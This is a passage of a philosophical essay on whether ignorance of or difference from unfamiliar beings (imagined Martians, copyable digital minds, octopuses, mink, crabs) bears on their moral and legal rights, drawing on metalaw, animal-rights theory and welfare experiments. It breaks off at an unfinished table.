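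Creatures that feel pain seem to meet all the conditions. Pain makes their lives worse and relief makes them better, and Scanlon says both seem directly comparable with human suffering and relief. An octopus that feels pain would therefore pass his comparability test, even if we did not understand most of its life. Scanlon does not claim that his conditions are sufficient, and he leaves open whether a being must also be able to understand moral argument. But he finds it extremely implausible that beings who cannot obey moral rules or offer anything in return have no moral protection at all.

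A Martian living on Earth might report that radio broadcasts at noon are bad for it. Its trustee would know that silence at noon would be better for the Martian, but not whether a broadcast is as trivial to it as a mosquito bite or as terrible as the death of a child. If the broadcasts carried flood warnings, the trustee would not know whether it was reasonable to demand that they stop. The trustee's ignorance would therefore affect what people can say they owe the Martian.

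Even so, Scanlon's condition is that two beings' goods are comparable, which can be true even if no one has managed to compare them. Some duties also require almost no comparison, such as the duty in Cochrane's example not to torture an animal for amusement. If someone broadcast at noon purely to upset the Martian, its trustee could object without knowing how upsetting the noise was.

The Martian could also say how much food or sleep it would give up for an hour of silence, which is roughly what preference tests try to find out about animals. Its answer would show how much silence mattered to it compared with food or sleep, but not how to weigh its life against a human one. People cannot make exact comparisons among themselves either. Two people with toothache do not know which of them is in more pain, but nobody concludes that either lacks a claim to treatment.

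### Thompson's puzzle about wronging

Even if people understood Martians perfectly and could compare a Martian's good with their own, it might still be unclear whether a human could wrong a Martian. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the philosopher Michael Thompson starts from the difference between duties *to* someone and duties merely *regarding* them. If you killed a woman to give her organs to five patients, you would wrong *her*, but someone who breaks a law protecting rare birds need not wrong the birds.

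Thompson argues that wronging requires the two parties to belong to a common system. He imagines two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who by chance have developed the same language and the same law of contract without any contact. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the mountains, take each other for fellow countrymen and complete the ceremony that makes a contract. Each thinks the other is now bound. Thompson says there is no contract, because one is relying on Lombard law and the other on Schlombard law, and these are separate laws even though their content is the same.

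From cases like this he concludes that people can owe things to one another only within a group whose members typically grasp the relation from both sides, and do so for a common reason and not by coincidence. An infant can still be a member of the moral group, because it belongs to a kind in which this understanding normally develops. Thompson then considers what might connect you with Sylvia in the moral case:

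- *A shared practice.* David Hume thought that justice rested on custom. But then nobody could wrong people who lived outside the custom. A kindly conqueror who killed a few of them in order to bring better institutions to the rest would do the victims no injustice.
- *A shared form of life.* On the view that Thompson associates with Aristotle, a sense of justice is part of normal human development, much as language is. This covers every human being but leaves out Martians. It must also explain how people can know, without studying humanity as a biologist would, that Stalin wronged the blind minstrels of Ukraine when he ordered them shot.
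- *Shared reason.* For Immanuel Kant, the group includes all reasoning beings. But if humans and Martians evolved separately, they might have the same ideas about rights only by coincidence, like the Lombards and the Schlombards. Kant can avoid this by holding that one law of reason is at work in every reasoning creature in the universe, which is a remarkable claim about nature.

Thompson thinks each answer faces a serious objection, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved. In defence of the Aristotelian view, he notes that virtues other than justice might keep people from harming Martians at a first meeting. The two species might later develop common practices, and could then wrong each other under them.

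The Aristotelian answer would give Griffin a reason to exclude Martians that did not depend on ignorance, but it would not depend on any difference in how they live either. Thompson also imagines "twin humans" on a distant planet, exactly like us inside but with a separate origin. On the Aristotelian view, they have a different form of life from ours, so a human visitor could not wrong them at a first meeting. Yet if the visitor tortured one of them for fun, it is hard to believe that the victim would have no complaint of its own. The problem seems to be the demand for a common origin.

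The demand that right-holders should typically understand the relation is also doubtful. Contracts and chess require this understanding because both parties take part in them, but a being can be hurt without taking part in that way. Joseph Raz's interest theory, for example, requires only that the holder's well-being be a sufficient reason for someone else's duty. Thompson suspects that this definition already assumes a special two-sided connection between the holder and the duty-bearer. He may be right, but it does not follow that the holder must belong to a kind that understands the connection. If this were required, nobody could wrong an octopus, no matter how much scientists learned about octopuses.

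### Haley's rule for strangers

A few lawyers have tried to say what intelligent species would owe each other before they had any practices in common. The American lawyer Andrew Haley called this subject metalaw. In a talk in Rome in 1956, he described existing law as "starkly anthropocentric" because it dealt only with relations between human beings. He thought the Golden Rule had the same fault. If we treat others as we would like them to treat us, we take our own needs as the standard, and a being with different needs might die as a result. He proposed instead that we treat others as they would have us treat them.

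Haley also wanted to bar human ships from landing on an inhabited world unless the inhabitants had invited them and the landing would injure neither side. According to *Making Outer Space Legal* (2025), a history of the idea, he said it would be better to destroy mankind than to break these conditions. The history connects his interest in aliens with the Cold War, when the United States wanted its satellites to be free to pass over other countries. Haley used the possible existence of other intelligent beings to argue that no nation's sovereignty should extend upwards without limit. He also had in mind the precedent of the sixteenth-century Spanish jurists who defended the peoples of the Americas against conquest. His political motives help to explain why a practising lawyer took up such a remote problem, though they do not make the rule any better or worse.

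Following Haley's rule requires knowing a good deal about how aliens want to be treated. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, points out that humans would have to interact with aliens to find this out, and that doing so might damage the aliens' society. Merely learning that a more advanced civilisation existed might change how they lived. Haley's requirement of an invitation does not avoid this problem, since someone has to make contact to receive one, but it does reduce the danger, because radio contact cannot spread disease.

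The rule also gives no guidance when wishes conflict. Bohlander (2021), in *Metalaw*, argues that it defeats itself if both sides follow it, because each must give way to the other. He adapts an example about victorious aliens who customarily enslave and eat their defeated enemies, and who would be deeply offended if their human allies did not join in. The rule seems to require both that the humans take part and that the aliens excuse them, and there is no judge to settle the matter. The example is a little unfair to Haley, since his rule would presumably also protect the defeated enemies, who do not want to be eaten. But Bohlander is right that a law between parties who want incompatible things needs to say more than "do what they want".

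### Fasan's eleven rules

In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan published a more detailed system. As Freitas explains in *The Legal Rights of Extraterrestrials* (1977), Fasan assumed that the aliens were alive, three-dimensional, physically detectable and intelligent, and had a will to live. He then used Kant's test of whether everyone could adopt a principle as a general law to derive eleven rules, in descending order of importance. The numbers in the table show Fasan's order, but the rows are sorted by how much knowledge of the other species each rule requires, from least to most.

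| Fasan's rule | What one species must know about the other | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Demand no impossibility | What it is able to do, or nothing if one makes no demands | Little |
| 2. No species has to obey a rule when obedience would amount to suicide | Nothing, when its own survival is at stake | Little |
| 3. All intelligent species have equal rights in principle | That it is intelligent | Little |
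| 7. A species may defend itself against harmful acts | That it is the source of the harm | Little |
| 10. Keep agreements | What the two sides agreed | Little, once they can communicate |
| 4. Respect self-determination | How it makes decisions | Some |
| 6. Respect its living space | Where it lives and what it uses | Some |
| 8. Preserving one species comes before developing another | What threatens its survival | Some |
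| 5. Avoid harm | Everything that might injure it, perhaps including contact | A great deal |
| 9. Repair any damage | What its condition was before, and how to restore it | A great deal |
| 11. Helping is an ethical principle, not a legal duty | What would benefit it | A great deal |

"Demand no impossibility" is easy to follow in ignorance, because a species can always comply by demanding nothing. "Avoid harm" is much harder, because a crew could take every precaution they knew of and still poison a planet. Haley had listed radio waves, light signals, heat, radiation, germs and even human ideas as things that might affect other beings.

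Metalaw gives the argument from ignorance some support. Fasan, quoted by Bohlander, remarks that the rule against harm is the first to assign one species a real duty towards another. It is also the first in his ordering of the rules to require a great deal of knowledge. The rules that strangers could apply immediately give little guidance on how to treat anyone.

But people can follow the rule against harm in part. A crew who know only that a planet is inhabited know enough not to bomb it, and they can stay away until they know more. Ignorance about a being is therefore often a reason to be more careful with it, not to think that it has no claims. The rule is harder to follow when doing nothing might also be harmful. Suppose the crew see an asteroid heading for the planet, and can deflect it only with an explosion whose radiation might be worse for the inhabitants than the impact. They cannot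 tell which choice would do less harm without knowing more about who lives there.

American law in 1977 would have given a visiting alien little protection. Freitas noted that it defined an animal as any living being, other than a human, that could move voluntarily. An alien starship pilot would therefore have counted as an animal, with no more legal rights than a stray cat. The definition would have applied even if everyone understood the pilot's needs.

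Critics have also attacked the assumptions behind Fasan's rules. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, objects that Kant divided creatures into the rational and the non-rational and ignored the possibility of minds of a higher order than ours. Such minds might find Kant's test no more useful for dealing with humans than we find it for dealing with termites. Freitas would replace the test with the principle that living beings should keep the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe as low as possible. Under this principle, the more order a being creates, the greater its rights.

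This has the advantage that people could apply it without knowing anything about how an alien's life felt. But its consequences are alarming. Under Freitas's "Rule of Submission", a species should willingly submit to the order-creating acts of another that creates more order, provided the information gained exceeds the disorder the submitting species suffers. A theory that could require a species to accept torment for the sake of information fails to account for what makes harm matter.

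Korbitz (2010), in *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, doubts that the aliens would be living organisms. Many people expect that humans would first meet an intelligent machine. Korbitz warns that metalaw may rest on the false assumption that intelligence implies sentience, free will or mortality. If a machine kept a thousand copies of itself in storage, for example, it would be hard to say what counted as suicide under Fasan's second rule. A machine that was intelligent but felt nothing would also fail Scanlon's condition that a being have a point of view. Its moral standing would then be in doubt, as well as the content of its rights.

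Bohlander's most general complaint is that humans wrote all these rules with only themselves as evidence. He calls current expectations about the kindness or hostility of aliens "a figment of our own ethical imagination", and recommends that people first work out how they themselves would behave. Thought experiments in general have a similar limit, because an imagined Martian has only the features its author gives it. The example can show that two ideas are distinct, or that a theory has an implication few people would accept, but it cannot show that any real creature resembles the Martian, or how hard it would be to learn what an octopus needs.

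Reactions to very strange cases may also be unreliable. Thompson contrasts intuitions about Martians, who are hard to think about at all, with the firm knowledge from twentieth-century history that it is wrong to kill people for a beautiful cause. His twin humans are a better test than Martians in this respect because they are so much like us.

### Digital minds that can copy themselves

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman consider imagined minds that run as computer software. Some of these minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral or political status. But their natures could differ so much from ours that current human norms would not always be appropriate for them.

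Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the world with digital minds*, argue that many moral practices rest on assumptions about human nature that digital minds need not satisfy. One of these assumptions concerns reproduction. They point out that copying software exactly is quick and easy given enough computers to run the copies, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a small part of a human lifetime as the human population does over several centuries.

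Suppose each digital mind had a right to one vote and a right to reproduce freely. If one mind and all its copies each made a new copy every day, there would be about 8.6 billion of them after thirty-three days, more than the number of humans. If the copies shared the original's opinions, they could win any election. A society would have to restrict copying, give each copy less than a full vote, or let power go to whoever copied themselves fastest. The last option would formally preserve both rights but defeat the purpose of equal votes, which is to share power among people with different interests. An equal basic income would have a similar problem, because with enough digital citizens each share would be too small to keep a human alive.

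Copied minds are the strongest case for the argument from difference. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes both equal suffrage and a right to found a family. These fit together easily among humans because a child takes nine months to produce and many years to reach voting age, and may well disagree with the parents by then. Griffin calls such facts practicalities, and human rights depend on them even when nobody mentions them. A society with copied minds would have to redesign one of these two basic political rights, whereas the Martian who could regrow a kidney needed only a different rule about kidneys.

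This problem arises from people's knowledge of how copying works, not from ignorance. They could understand copying without having any idea what it was like to be a digital mind. Scanlon's comparability condition would not necessarily exclude such minds either. Their good might be comparable with ours and outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that mass-produced minds could gain vast collective benefits from relatively few resources.

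The case supports giving digital minds different political rights, but it does not show that they should have none. For example, a society might let minds copy themselves freely but make the original and its copies share one vote. That seems reasonable on the day of copying, but it becomes less fair if the copies live apart for twenty years and develop different interests. The rule might therefore have to let them acquire separate votes over time. Such arrangements would be complicated, but not necessarily unmanageable.

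*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises Bostrom and Shulman's proposals as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. Its author thinks they try to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration without noticing a problem with its basic worldview. The Declaration assumes, among other things, that it is clear where one person ends and another begins. If a mind split into a thousand copies for an afternoon and then merged their memories, people would have to decide how many right-holders there were before deciding how many votes to give it. That question could be harder than any question about what the rights contained.

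All this assumes that copied software could have interests and that the copies would vote alike. Imagining such minds can show that two rights would conflict if both assumptions were true, but it can't show that either assumption is true. The conflict also doesn't extend to every right. If the copies could suffer, a person could refrain from torturing eight billion of them as easily as one. A right not to be switched off would be more like the right to an income, because each additional copy would need hardware and electricity. The argument from difference is therefore much more persuasive about votes and resources, which people have to divide, than about protection from cruelty.

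## Theories of animal rights that allow for ignorance

People know of more than a million species of animals but have studied few of them closely. Theorists of animal rights have suggested several ways to deal with this ignorance. Alasdair Cochrane begins with a right that requires almost no knowledge of the animal. Martha Nussbaum would have experts study each species and list what it needs, while Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka would leave wild animals in control of their own territory. Jonathan Birch asks what precautions are reasonable when nobody is sure whether an animal feels anything.

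### One certain right and many uncertain ones

Cochrane gives the example of an animal's right not to suffer excruciating pain for someone else's amusement. This one clear case refutes a critic who accepts that animals have interests but denies that any of them is strong enough to justify a duty. Cochrane adds that disagreement about the precise content of animals' rights is no reason to deny that they have any.

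Cochrane's example is convincing partly because a person who hurts an animal for fun normally knows that it hurts. Most harm to animals is instead a side effect of farming, building or shipping, and the people who cause it may not realise they are doing so. The example therefore shows that animals can have rights, but not how to find out what their other rights are.

For those, Cochrane looks to what each creature needs for a minimally decent life. Human rights already vary in this way. Adults have a right to marry that young children lack, children have a right to state protection if they lose their families, and disabled people have a right to help getting around. Nobody concludes that these groups have fundamentally different kinds of rights. Cochrane adds that a newborn baby's basic interests may be closer to a newborn animal's than to an adult human's. If so, the argument from difference,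 which Griffin used to confine human rights to human agents, would also divide human beings from one another.

Cochrane also distinguishes prima facie rights, which hold in general, from concrete rights, which hold once someone has weighed everything relevant in a particular situation. Suppose two patients both have a prima facie right to healthcare. One has a mild illness that only an extremely expensive pill can cure, and the same money would treat the other's much more serious condition. The first patient then has no concrete right to the pill.

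Ignorance makes it harder to work out an animal's concrete rights. Cochrane would resolve conflicts by comparing the strength of the interests at stake, without giving extra weight to any species. The comparison is easy for dog-fighting, where the dogs could lose their lives and the spectators only their entertainment. But keepers who have one spare tank for a cuttlefish and a seahorse may not know which animal would suffer more without it.

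Cochrane would replace human rights with "sentient rights" that cover humans and other animals. In a related proposal, the legal scholar Saskia Stucki's *One Rights* (2023) presents human and animal rights as interdependent, partly because humans and animals share environments and the dangers of damaging them. Stucki distinguishes fundamental animal rights, such as the rights to life and bodily integrity, from the "simple" rights that animals may have under existing welfare laws. One simple right is a chick's right that anyone who kills it use a fast method, such as gassing. This right is far more definite than a right to life but protects the chick far less. The example shows the risk of recognising only the rights that are easiest to specify, though Griffin never claimed that a definite right must be valuable.

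### Nussbaum's lists for each form of life

Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, offers a method for working out what an animal's rights contain, drawn from the capabilities approach that she and Amartya Sen developed for human beings. The approach judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, not just by their income or satisfaction. *Working with and for Animals* (Nussbaum, 2017) lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In Nussbaum's view, a country must secure a minimum level of each for its people to be just.

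For animals, Nussbaum proposes a separate list for each species. Roughly, the method is:

1. Take the general headings of the human list as a template, leaving out human details such as freedom of the press.
2. Turn each heading into questions about the species. How long does it normally live in the wild? How does it move about, and what groups does it form? What would it be for this animal to play, or to live in intolerable fear?
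3. Put the questions to people who know the animals well.
4. Set a reasonable threshold for each important capability, and treat it as an injustice if people wrongfully keep an animal below it.
5. Revise the list as knowledge grows.

In *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*, an interview with Jack McCordick, Nussbaum said that elephants need a herd led by females, which the males leave and rejoin, whereas dolphins need a pod of about 35 to 40 others. Both needs come under affiliation, one of the capabilities on her list. Nussbaum relies on scientists who have lived with baboons or elephants for years, and accepts that this is harder with marine mammals. There are no such experts on most cephalopod species, so their lists would consist mainly of unanswered questions, though keepers would at least know what to investigate.

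The method can reveal deprivation that someone looking only for signs of pain would miss. Nussbaum points out that an animal raised in captivity cannot long for a habitat it has never known. A cuttlefish hatched in a bare tank may show no distress at having nowhere to hide, but someone who compared its life with the lives of wild cuttlefish might notice what it lacks.

An obvious objection is that applying a list designed for human beings to other animals will impose human values on them. Nussbaum makes a similar complaint about the lawyer Steven Wise, who seeks legal rights for chimpanzees, elephants and whales because they resemble humans. A documentary about Wise's campaign dwells on apes that use sign language, which apes do not use among themselves in the wild. Nussbaum calls this a pet trick that has little to do with how apes live. Yet Nussbaum also asks what it is for an animal to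 be "humiliated and not respected", and it is far from clear that an octopus can feel humiliated. The heading "affiliation" might also lead a well-meaning keeper to give a solitary octopus a companion, even though the octopus might eat it.

Nussbaum can reply that the headings are only prompts for questions, and that the answer to a question about affiliation may be that the octopus needs to be alone. Her theory does have to assume some likeness between humans and other animals. Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder* explains that she thinks other animals are fundamentally unlike us in their senses and ways of life but, like us, set goals and pursue them. Starting from human life does limited harm if evidence about the species can correct the list. A more serious risk is that something important to the animal fits under no human heading, so nobody thinks to ask about it. People cannot sense the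 Earth's magnetic field, for example, and might be slow to ask whether a building disturbs an animal that navigates by it.

Some of the judgements behind a list of activities to protect are moral, and evidence cannot settle them. Male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs, and this is as characteristic of lions as hunting. Anyone who leaves infanticide off the list is applying a human moral standard. That seems unavoidable, since choosing which human activities to protect is also a moral question. Applying such a standard is different from assuming that a lion wants what a human would want in its place, which is a factual mistake.

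### Territory for wild animals

Donaldson and Kymlicka, who work at Queen's University in Canada, set out their theory in the book *Zoopolis* (2011). Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, restate it in reply to critics. They hold that all animals have an inviolable right that humans not harm or kill them for human benefit. For Donaldson and Kymlicka this basic protection is universal, but an animal's other rights depend on its relationship with human society:

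- Domesticated animals belong to a society they share with humans, so they are citizens with rights such as healthcare.
- Wild animals belong to communities of their own, which have sovereignty over their territory.
- "Liminal" animals, such as city pigeons, live among humans without being domesticated. They are "denizens", residents with some of the rights of each of the other groups.

This explains why a society might owe regular vet visits to a dog but not to a fox. Including foxes in a public health scheme would mean trapping them, controlling what they ate and vaccinating them by force. Donaldson and Kymlicka think wild animals need secure habitats more than medical care. A hogfish on the reef off Belize gains nothing from the freedom to travel anywhere in the world, but losing the reef would be a disaster for it. Donaldson and Kymlicka would therefore stop all further building, road-making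 and mining in wild animals' territory.

Cochrane objects that wild animals do not know or respect borders, and that predators and their prey do not form a community. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that sovereignty is meant to protect important interests, and that animals need not live peacefully together to have it. The animals of a reef, for example, all depend on it even though they may eat one another.

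Protecting territory is also useful when people know little about the animals that live there. A government that leaves a reef alone preserves whatever the animals there depend on, including things no biologist has discovered, whereas Nussbaum's lists cover only what somebody has thought to include.

Ignorance is also a reason not to intervene in nature on animals' behalf. If rangers removed the wolves from a forest to save the deer, the deer might multiply, strip the vegetation and starve. Donaldson and Kymlicka recognise this kind of danger in human affairs, and compare some foreign interventions to chemotherapy that kills the patient along with the disease. An argument from fallibility would weaken as ecologists learned more, but their main argument for leaving wild animals alone is that people could end predation and hunger in nature only by taking away animals' freedom. To save songbirds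 from falcons, for instance, people would have to keep the birds apart, which would turn the wild into a zoo. Donaldson and Kymlicka do allow more limited help, such as distracting a predator or stopping a plague that threatens a whole ecosystem.

The philosopher Oscar Horta argues in *Zoopolis, Interventions and the State of Nature* that this rests on far too optimistic a view of wild animals' lives. Most animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die in pain soon after coming into existence. Sovereignty seems to do little for these animals except leave them to die young. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that many of them have little chance of a good life, but reply that a programme to save them would destroy the freedom of the animals that can flourish, and that even a short-lived animal is better off if no bulldozer crushes it.

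The reply is a good reason not to try to manage the whole of nature, but it is a weaker objection to help that leaves animals free. European governments have vaccinated wild foxes against rabies by scattering bait, without trapping or confining them. Donaldson and Kymlicka could welcome measures like this, so part of their disagreement with Horta is about what people can do safely.

### Whether it takes less knowledge to avoid harm than to help

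Negative rights require others only to refrain from doing something, but they may still be hard to respect when people do not understand an animal. With some animals, such as sea turtles, people can need expertise to avoid causing harm as well as to help.

Turtle hatchlings usually leave their nests at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally the sea. Lamps behind the beach can draw them inland, where they dry out, are eaten by other animals or are run over by cars. The owner of the first hotel on a nesting beach might put up lights so that guests do not trip on the steps, without ever touching a turtle or having any reason to suspect harm. To avoid harming hatchlings, the owner would have to know how they find the sea. Anyone who comes across a turtle stranded on its back can help without that knowledge, by turning it over.

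| | Little knowledge needed | Much knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not harming | Not burning a cuttlefish with a cigarette | Not lighting a beach where turtles nest |
| Helping | Turning over a stranded turtle | Treating a sick cuttlefish |

In a similar case that Nussbaum discusses, a US federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the Navy's plans for using sonar broke the law on marine mammals. Nussbaum told McCordick that the sonar caused whales no physical pain, but the judges noted that even sounds below 180 decibels could make marine mammals stop communicating or feeding, interrupt their mating and separate them from their calves. The court did not give whales standing to sue, but it held that the government had to reduce the harm as far as practicable even if the programme had only a "negligible impact" on a species. The disruption was apparent only to people who knew how whales normally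 behave.

How much people need to know therefore depends less on whether a duty is negative or positive than on how an action affects the animal. A burn injures an animal directly, and the animal's reaction makes the harm fairly obvious. Lamps and sonar harm animals by interfering with how they navigate or communicate, so people have to understand something about the animals' lives before they can see the danger.

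The common view is partly right, because people who know nothing about an animal can often avoid harming it by staying away. Someone who never builds on the beach doesn't need to know how turtle hatchlings find the sea. No equally simple policy guarantees that people will help animals. The simplicity of staying away is part of the appeal of giving wild animals territory, but staying away is not enough when light and noise cross borders. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka includes cross-border pollution among the burdens that sovereignty should prevent. A hotel just outside a turtle reserve could violate the turtles' sovereignty with its lights, and its owner would still need to learn that the lights were harmful.

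The hatchlings, like the cuttlefish that ate only in the dark, could have had a right before anyone knew what it required, and the owner would not have been to blame at first. But once guests began finding dead hatchlings on the road, the owner would have had a duty to find out why, and then to shade the lamps or turn them off during the nesting season. *Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014) agrees with Raz that the duties matching a right are open-ended, and adds that sensitivity to others' rights leads people to recognise duties they might otherwise overlook.

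### How a precaution differs from a right

*Animal Rights* distinguishes not knowing whether an action will violate a being's rights from not knowing whether the being has any. The turtle case involves the first kind of uncertainty, since we don't know what the lights do. The second kind arises with some other animals, such as crabs. Boiling a crab alive would be terrible for it if it can feel pain, but some scientists doubt that it can.

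Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who led a 2021 review of sentience in octopuses and crabs, proposes taking precautions to protect some animals without first proving that they are sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence meets two conditions. It must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions against them. The precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and Birch suggests four tests for this: they should be permissible in principle, adequate to reduce the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society handles similar risks. Because these judgements involve values as well as facts, Birch would ask panels of ordinary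 citizens to make them with advice from experts.

A rule requiring restaurants to stun crabs before boiling them might well pass these tests, while a ban on all crab fishing would be harder to justify. Birch's requirement that the evidence be rich enough for designing precautions resembles the manageability premise, since both depend on whether people know enough to act. But Birch uses the requirement to decide when policy should protect an animal, not whether the animal has rights.

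Another approach is to multiply the probability that a being has rights by the weight those rights would carry. Suppose that spraying a field would kill ten million insects, that there is a one in a thousand chance that they have a right to life, and that each such right would weigh a ten-thousandth as much as a human being's. If these weights can be added together, the insects' possible rights count for as much as one human right to life, because 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 1. If the chance were one in a hundred, they would count for as much as ten. Nobody knows the numbers well enough to choose between these answers. The method also fails if rights have infinite weight, since any chance above zero would then give an infinite result. Some ethicists ignore chances below a threshold, but *Animal Rights* reports that the proposed thresholds range from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion.

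Whichever approach people take, a precaution differs from a right. Whether a precaution is reasonable depends on the evidence and the burden of taking it, while whether an animal has a moral right depends on what the animal is like. Suppose crabs feel nothing. A cook who stunned them still took a reasonable precaution, but the crabs never had a right against painful treatment, and a cook who didn't stun them wronged no crab. If crabs do feel pain, the second cook may have wronged them even if the evidence at the time was weak. *Zoopolitan Citizenship* adds that a proxy for a right-holder speaks for someone, "and not merely for something". An inspector who checks the stunning equipment, by contrast, does not have to speak for anyone.

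The law can blur this distinction. A legislature unsure whether crabs are sentient could give them a legal right to stunning as a precaution. Crabs would then have the legal right even though they might not have a matching moral right.

### When people grant rights by mistake

Recognising rights too readily can also do harm. Someone who mistakes a young land tortoise for a sea turtle, and thinks it has a right to reach the water, may put it in the sea and drown it. A right to safety from predators makes sense for a pet rabbit, but if Donaldson and Kymlicka are correct, enforcing it for every songbird would ruin the lives of songbirds as well as falcons.

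Mistaken rights can also burden people without helping any animal. If a government banned a pesticide to protect an insect that felt nothing, farmers might lose part of their harvest, and the money and effort spent enforcing the ban might have gone to an animal that did suffer. Cochrane responds to the worry about too many rights by saying that each new right needs an argument. Someone must identify the interest, measure its strength and weigh it against competing interests. This requirement rules out many bad proposals, but people who know little about an animal cannot measure its interests with confidence.

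A right to a suitable habitat would not have entitled the tortoise to be in the sea, so its rescuer was mistaken about what the right required. When people know little about an animal, it makes sense to state its rights in general terms and to choose measures that they can reverse. A hotel owner who shades the lamps can uncover them if the hatchlings still go the wrong way, but nobody can revive a drowned tortoise. General wording does not help when the animal has no interests, as with the insect that felt nothing. Birch's tests are more useful then, because they require people to consider the burdens a precaution would create before imposing it.

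## Experiments and surveys on how well we can learn what others need

A hotel owner who shades the lamps behind a nesting beach can see whether the turtle hatchlings then head for the sea. Scientists often learn about animals in the same way, by changing something in their surroundings and recording how they respond. Experiments and surveys cast doubt on two assumptions behind the argument from ignorance. The first is that such methods cannot teach us enough about unfamiliar lives to say what we owe the beings who live them. The second is that we understand other humans well enough.

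### What mink will pay for

Fur farms keep American mink in wire cages about 90 centimetres long and 40 wide, with a nest box, drinking water and a paste-like food. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long, sleep in several nests, and swim and dive for prey. Critics of fur farming inferred that caged mink must be frustrated, while defenders argued that the animals' good health and breeding success showed they had adapted.

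A demand experiment can help resolve such a dispute by measuring how hard an animal will work for something. The experimenters make the animal work for each resource, for example by pushing a heavy door, and increase the effort required in steps. If the animal gives up as soon as the door gets heavier, the resource probably matters little to it.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, gave each of 16 adult mink a standard farm cage that led to seven compartments. One had a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Others contained a raised platform, a second nest, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, or unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed every day. The last was empty, to measure how heavy a door the mink would open just for more space. The doors started with no added weight, and the researchers added a quarter of a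 kilogram each week, up to 1.25 kilograms. The mink lived in the apparatus day and night, so they could not wait for a chance to swim without opening a weighted door.

The researchers compared the resources using four measures, three of which come from economics and also appear in Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough's *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*:

- The *reservation price* is the highest price the animal will pay, here the heaviest door it will push.
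- *Total expenditure*, which behavioural ecologists favour, is all the effort the animal spends on the resource over a given time.
- *Consumer surplus* is the difference between what the animal would pay and what it has to pay. If a mink would push a 1.25-kilogram door to reach the pool and the door weighs 0.25 kilograms, its surplus on that visit is one kilogram.
- *Price elasticity* is how sharply visits fall as the price rises. If a 10% heavier door cut visits to the toys by 8% and visits to the pool by 2%, the elasticities would be about −0.8 and −0.2. The mink would be keener to keep the pool.

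The pool came first on all four measures. These mink had grown up in farm conditions, and their ancestors had lived in captivity for more than seventy generations.

The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. It rose by about 34% when the mink lost the pool and by 50% when they lost their food, but did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes the first two responses as indistinguishable, which may be too strong. The test statistic it gives for the difference, 2.47, would normally count as significant with 14 animals, so either the figure or the conclusion seems to be a mistake. Cortisol also rose most in the mink that became most active, so the increase may partly reflect exertion. The experiment is better evidence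 that losing the pool was stressful than that it was as stressful as losing food.

All these mink had also used a pool before they lost it, whereas farmed mink have never had one. Vinke (2006) cites two earlier studies that found no difference in stereotypical behaviour, such as repetitive pacing, between mink housed with and without swimming water. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, a review of this research, reports that demand experiments consistently show mink value swimming water highly, but that the wider evidence is mixed. The preference therefore seems well established, and the dispute is about how much mink suffer if they never get to swim.

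Experimenters didn't need to know how swimming feels to a mink to discover that mink will work for the chance to swim. But a demand experiment can rank only what the experimenters think to offer. If Mason and colleagues had left out the pool, some other compartment would have come first, and readers might have concluded that mink mainly needed that. Similarly, the aquarium had to try darkness to discover that its cuttlefish wanted to eat in the dark.

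### Pain in octopuses and crabs

An animal's willingness to work for something does not show that it can feel pain, and neither does pulling away from a hot surface, which can be a reflex. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook published a test that looked for more than a reflex in pygmy octopuses. It worked as follows:

1. Each octopus explored a tank with spotted walls at one end and striped walls at the other, and Crook recorded which end it preferred.
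2. The next day, Crook injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of some octopuses and salt water into an arm of others, then confined each animal for 20 minutes at the end it had preferred.
3. Several hours later the octopuses could choose again. Those injected with acid now avoided that end, while those injected with salt water had not changed their preference.
4. Other octopuses received acid and spent 20 minutes at their preferred end. Crook then gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and confined them at the other end, which they later came to prefer. Octopuses that received lidocaine after salt water showed no such change.

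Each group had only seven or eight animals. The octopuses also groomed the spot where the acid was injected, and recordings from their nerves showed prolonged activity that lidocaine stopped.

Step 3 is good evidence that the octopuses learned to avoid a place where something bad had happened to them. Step 4 is less conclusive. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out that no group received acid followed by salt water in place of lidocaine. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the octopuses moved to the other end because they valued the relief they got there or because they were avoiding the end where they had been in pain. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) still lists the missing group as an important limitation.

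Crook's experiment was one of more than 300 studies that Jonathan Birch's team considered in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021). The team set out eight criteria for sentience, none of which proves it alone. The table gives the team's confidence that octopuses, cuttlefish and true crabs meet each one.

| Criterion | Octopuses | Cuttlefish | True crabs |
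|---|---|---|---|
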